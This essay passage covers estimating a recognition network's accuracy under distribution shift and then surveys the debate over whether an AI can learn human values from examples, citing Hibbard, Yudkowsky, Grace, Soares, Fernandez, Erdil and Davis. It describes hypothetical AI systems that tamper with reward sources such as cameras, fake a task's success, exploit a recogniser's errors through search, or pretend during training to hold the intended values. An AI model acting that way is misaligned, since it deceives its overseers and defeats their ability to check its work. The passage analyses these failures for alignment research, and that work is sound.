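estimated accuracy = familiar accuracy − (familiar average confidence − new average confidence)

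In the example with the new site, accuracy on familiar images is 88 percent. If average confidence on those images is also 88 percent and falls to about 78 percent at the new site, the method estimates accuracy there at about 78 percent. The true accuracy is 60 percent, so the method detects a drop but underestimates it.

Average thresholded confidence sets a threshold that 88 percent of the familiar images exceed, matching the network's accuracy on those images. It then uses the share of new images that exceed the threshold as its accuracy estimate. In the example, the estimate is roughly 73 percent, which is closer but still too high. Both methods overestimate accuracy because the network is overconfident at the new site. Real errors can be smaller, as they were for the better estimates in Rosenfeld and Garg's tests.

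Deng and colleagues found that it helps to consider how varied the answers are as well. A network that confidently calls every picture "cattle" has probably failed, although its average confidence is high. They put the softmax probabilities for n images and k classes into a table P and calculate its nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values, numbers that describe how strongly the rows point in different directions:

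score = ‖P‖* / √(min(n, k) × n)

With two images and two classes, the score is 1 if the network is certain of a different class for each image. It is 0.71 if the network is certain of the same class for both, and 0.5 if it is completely undecided about both. This score tracked accuracy more reliably across collections than confidence alone. It can mislead when most images really do belong to one class, as with a camera that photographs almost only cattle, because correct answers then lower the score.

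Labelling a small random sample avoids these assumptions. By Hoeffding's inequality, 400 pictures drawn at random from the new site are enough to estimate the network's accuracy there to within 6.8 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, whatever has changed since the original test. The same pictures can be used to choose a new threshold.

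## The argument from recognition to learning human values

Some writers on AI alignment use the success of recognition networks as evidence about a much harder problem, which is how to give a powerful AI acceptable goals. Their argument has four steps:

1. Networks have learned complex concepts, such as the human face, from examples, although nobody could write down a full definition.
2. What people value is also a complex concept, and people can supply examples of it.
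3. Networks can therefore probably learn it about as well.
4. An AI guided by a concept learned that well would act acceptably.

Recognition accuracy is evidence for the first step. The fourth step determines which cases the accuracy has to cover.

### Smiles as a measure of happiness

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed an early version of this argument in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). He thought that laws for robots would always be ambiguous, and wanted machines to have values instead. Simple machines would first "learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human facial expressions", voices and body language. Designers would then build this recogniser into a more intelligent machine, which would be rewarded when people were happy. Hibbard warned against using a single number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing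 the deaths of unhappy people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, which worked on the risks of advanced AI, objected in 2003 that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would also satisfy such a machine. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) replied that an intelligent machine would learn what makes people happy in the long run, such as family life, freedom and enough food. He compared it to a baby, whose liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. The comparison holds only if a machine's values would develop as a child's do, which is the point in dispute.

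In a 2006 draft, Yudkowsky quoted the 2001 proposal and asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build recognition that would "exceed the recognition accuracy of current humans such as you and me", so the system would not mistake a molecular smiley for a happy person.

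A week later, in a reply also headed *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), Yudkowsky argued that any program can tell a smiley from a smiling person, since the two images have different pixels, but that it needs a rule to decide whether both belong in the class "smile". The training examples may fit many rules. If they show smiling people, frowning people, cats and boats, then "smiling people" and "anything with a smile shape" fit them equally well.

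Even tiny images can be sorted by many different rules. Four pixels, each black or white, can form 16 images, and there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways to sort these into smiles and non-smiles. Labels for ten of the images still leave 2⁶, or 64, sortings that fit. Yudkowsky's own example uses images of 256 by 256 pixels, and no feasible number of labels could narrow their possible sortings to one. The sorting a network learns therefore depends on the built-in biases of its training method.

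This count shows that a network's good results on familiar images don't determine how it will treat very different ones. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the story of the tank detector, which is probably a legend, but the pneumonia networks that used the hospital as a cue are a documented case. The count doesn't show that a network will learn the wrong rule, because it applies equally to dogs and teapots, which networks recognise well in new photographs.

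In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky added an objection that does not depend on recognition errors. Even if the network classified every human expression exactly as Hibbard would, the AI would please people only while it was too weak to produce smiles any other way. Once it was powerful enough, it would remove people's faces, fix them in a permanent smile and make endless copies. The network would be right to classify these as smiles, so the mistake would lie in using smiles as the goal. A version in Edge's essay collection *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) stresses that the early success would mislead people, who would see the AI making others smile and take this as confirmation that the method worked.

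Hibbard had already changed his proposal in 2004, suggesting that machines should keep learning what human happiness is and be corrected by whether people agreed. Yudkowsky answered that tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might then count as agreement. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) still wanted machines to learn human values statistically, but treated corruption of the source of reward as a central problem. His solution was to judge outcomes at one time by the values of people at another. An AI that judged the future by the values of people today, for example, would gain nothing by making people easier to please. This addresses the wired smile, but the AI would still need an accurate estimate of what today's people would think of a world that none of them has seen.

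### Grace's comparison with faces

Katja Grace wrote the 2022 essay for AI Impacts in response to one of Yudkowsky's later arguments, that human value is "fragile" because leaving out a single component could ruin the future. For instance, an AI with no equivalent of boredom might repeat one perfect moment for ever.

Grace replied that human faces could be called fragile in the same way, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. Yet networks trained on photographs of faces don't leave out noses. She showed eight faces from a website that generates portraits of people who don't exist, without picking the best ones, and all looked normal, though she had once seen one made of neon green goo. In her view, a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. A network that learns from many examples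 makes different mistakes. "If AI learns my values as well as it learns what faces look like", she wrote, it might plausibly carry them out better than she does.

Grace also argued that an AI's copy of human values need not be perfect. People's values differ, and the same person might reach different values after different periods of reflection. A future run by an AI whose values fell within that range might be no worse than one run by some other person. On this view, the AI's values need only be close enough to human ones, and Grace expected more training data to bring them closer. She made an exception for an AI that only pretends to have the intended values during training, because its real values could be almost anything.

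The faces are good evidence against the missing-nose kind of failure. Other results also suggest that Yudkowsky underestimated learning from examples. In 2008 he described training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of chess moves, and then having it play, as an example of a naive idea. Less than a decade later, a network from the Go program AlphaGo was trained on human games and then by playing against itself. Without looking ahead, it won 85 percent of its games against a strong older program.

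The evidence for a small distance is weaker. Ege Erdil, a critic of the essay, objected to measuring the difference between two sets of values with a single number. He argued that values that differ materially will differ greatly about some possible world. An AI's values can be very close to human values on average over familiar situations while the AI steers towards a situation where the two differ greatly. More data from familiar situations may not help, just as more photographs of wolves on snow wouldn't teach a network to ignore the snow.

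### Knowing what people value and acting on it

Another common reply is that a superintelligent AI will understand human values, just as it will understand chemistry, but may have no reason to act on them. On this view, Grace's example of faces is irrelevant, because few people doubted that a very capable AI could learn what a face is.

The reply works against anyone who expects good behaviour to follow from knowledge. It works less well against Hibbard, whose plan would reward the machine according to the recogniser's output, giving it a reason to act on what the recogniser had learned. The difficulty for his plan is that designers have to train the recogniser while they can still correct the AI, and the recogniser may not understand human values well enough by then. That difficulty shrinks if networks learn subtle concepts early, as the success with faces suggests they might.

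Designers would also have to ensure that the recogniser's scores reflect what is happening in the world. An AI could tamper with a camera to produce the frames that a video classifier scores highest, even if the classifier were perfectly accurate on genuine recordings.

### The most face-like image

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Yudkowsky's organisation was later called, questioned whether the networks had learned faces as well as Grace thought. He suggested asking them for "the faciest possible thing", and said that the images they rate as most face-like are monstrous. Ronny Fernandez relayed this point in his response to Grace and suggested that the world with the highest score for human value might be monstrous too.

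Defenders of Grace's analogy replied that face generators turn random numbers into pictures that resemble the training photographs, rather than searching for the highest score. One defender set all the random inputs of the face generator StyleGAN2-ADA to zero, the most probable setting, and got an ordinary face.

The two sides were talking about different calculations. Let p(x) be the probability of an image x among ordinary images, and p(face | x) the probability that a recogniser gives to "face". A generator that produces typical faces follows

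p(x | face) ∝ p(x) × p(face | x)

while a search for the most face-like image ignores p(x) and picks the x with the highest p(face | x). Suppose that the recogniser gives an ordinary portrait 0.99 and a grotesque pattern 0.9999, and that the pattern is a billion times rarer among ordinary images. The generator will produce the portrait nearly a billion times as often as the pattern, but the search will choose the pattern.

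Some image generators use an intermediate method, raising p(face | x) to a power w to make the result more face-like. In this example, the portrait remains more likely than the pattern until w reaches about 2,100. How far a system can safely push the score depends on how strongly it also favours typical images.

Grace's faces therefore show that networks can model typical faces, and Soares's images show that the image a recogniser scores highest can be far from typical. Both can be true of networks trained on the same photographs. For the argument about values, it matters whether the AI would search for the highest score or generate typical examples. An AI that ranks plans by score and carries out the best one resembles the search for the highest-scoring image. One defender suggested that an AI could instead generate plans typical of those that lead to good results, as a generator does with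 faces.

A critic replied that this would keep the AI close to what people have done before, even though many good futures would look strange today. The critic predicted that a generator trained on every kind of picture except faces, then steered by a face recogniser, would produce nightmarish faces or none at all. That experiment would test the analogy better than Grace's portraits do, because a plan for a new kind of future also has no close match in the training data.

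The generator that produced the portraits also received a great deal of correction. It was trained against a second network, which tried to tell generated faces from real photographs and kept learning from the generator's latest attempts. A recogniser of values would need a similar amount of correction, and people would have to provide it.

### Labels for good outcomes

Fernandez credited Erdil with pointing out a difference between faces and values that Fernandez considered important. People are nearly perfect at judging whether a picture looks like a face, partly because the picture only has to look like a face to people. They are much less reliable at judging whether a plan is good or a state of the world is valuable. A network trained on their judgements would learn to recognise what looks valuable to people.

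Suppose an AI has to keep a diamond safe in a room, and people check by watching a video. If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the people will label the result a success. A network that reproduces every label will have perfect measured accuracy, but it will also label this result a success. If faking success is easier than achieving it, an AI rewarded for that label will tend to fake it.

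Image recognition already has a mild version of this problem, since EVA-02 apparently learned some of the mistakes in ImageNet's labels. Auditors could correct those labels by looking at the pictures again for longer, but a second look may not help people judge a plan whose effects are hidden or decades away.

Fernandez's objection concerns mistakes more than disagreement. Grace's point that values cover a range partly addresses disagreement, because an AI could aim for outcomes that many people would accept. But it does not help when everyone approves of an outcome only because they have misunderstood it. This seems a more serious problem for the third step of the argument than the complexity of values, because better learning from the same labels would not solve it.

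### Accuracy when an AI searches for high scores

How accurate a recogniser of values needs to be depends on what the AI does with it. If the AI only helps a person sort familiar options, good accuracy on ordinary cases may be enough. If the AI acts alone in a changing world, the recogniser also has to handle unfamiliar cases, and the camera-trap networks show how much accuracy can fall on those. The hardest case is an AI that searches a huge number of plans for the one the recogniser scores highest, because the search will also find plans that the recogniser overrates.

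Suppose that one plan in a million is disastrous but gets a higher score than any good plan, and that the recogniser judges all the others correctly. Its accuracy is 99.9999 percent. If the AI considers N plans drawn at random and carries out the one with the highest score, the chance of disaster is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ:

| Plans considered | Chance that the AI picks a disastrous one (%) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 |
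| 1,000,000 | 63 |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995 |

Erdil argued that whether a low error rate is good enough depends on how much harm one failure can do. A face generator that fails once in a million attempts is excellent, because a bad portrait does very little harm and its developers can learn from it. If a single failure could be catastrophic, a low average error rate does not limit the damage.

Zack M. Davis applied research on adversarial examples to this problem in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024). He accepted that learning from data makes an AI less likely to leave out one component of value. But he argued that a function that is nearly always right about natural inputs is unsafe if it guides an enormous search for unnatural ones. The argument then depends on whether training can remove the errors that a search would find.

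Davis traced this disagreement to a 2018 exchange between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Yudkowsky expected that no reasonable amount of added computing power would rid networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method, of "weird squiggles" that a powerful intelligence could find. Christiano's best guess was that a large enough network with enough data would become robust through adversarial training.

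An experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo made Davis somewhat more hopeful. They trained networks to resist small changes to images, then searched for larger changes that would alter the networks' answers. They allowed changes of up to 30, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. Two ImageNet pictures typically differ by about 130 on this scale. The networks' remaining errors had become more like human ones. The changes that misled the networks also altered the judgements of people who saw the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, whereas random changes of the same size had no effect on people.

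The 2026 results from Bunzel and from Reznik and colleagues are less encouraging. Attacks still often mislead the best defended networks, and such networks still differ from people on contentious images. Christiano was predicting what much larger networks and more data could achieve, so neither result refutes him, but adversarial training has not yet removed the squiggles even from object recognition.

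Adversarial training would be harder to apply to values. A reply to Davis's essay points out that it needs a list of permitted changes and a correct label for every changed example. With images, researchers can assume that a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. Nobody has a comparable measure of distance between plans, and a small change to a plan can turn a good outcome into a terrible one. Asking people to label each new plan would be slow, and the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues suggests that a search can find cases that mislead people too.

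One critic of Hibbard's plan saw more promise in teaching an AI a narrower concept, such as being cautious or helpful, and using that AI to supervise more capable ones. The supervising AI would not need a full account of human values, but it would still have to judge correctly the plans that a more capable system had found by searching for ones it would approve.
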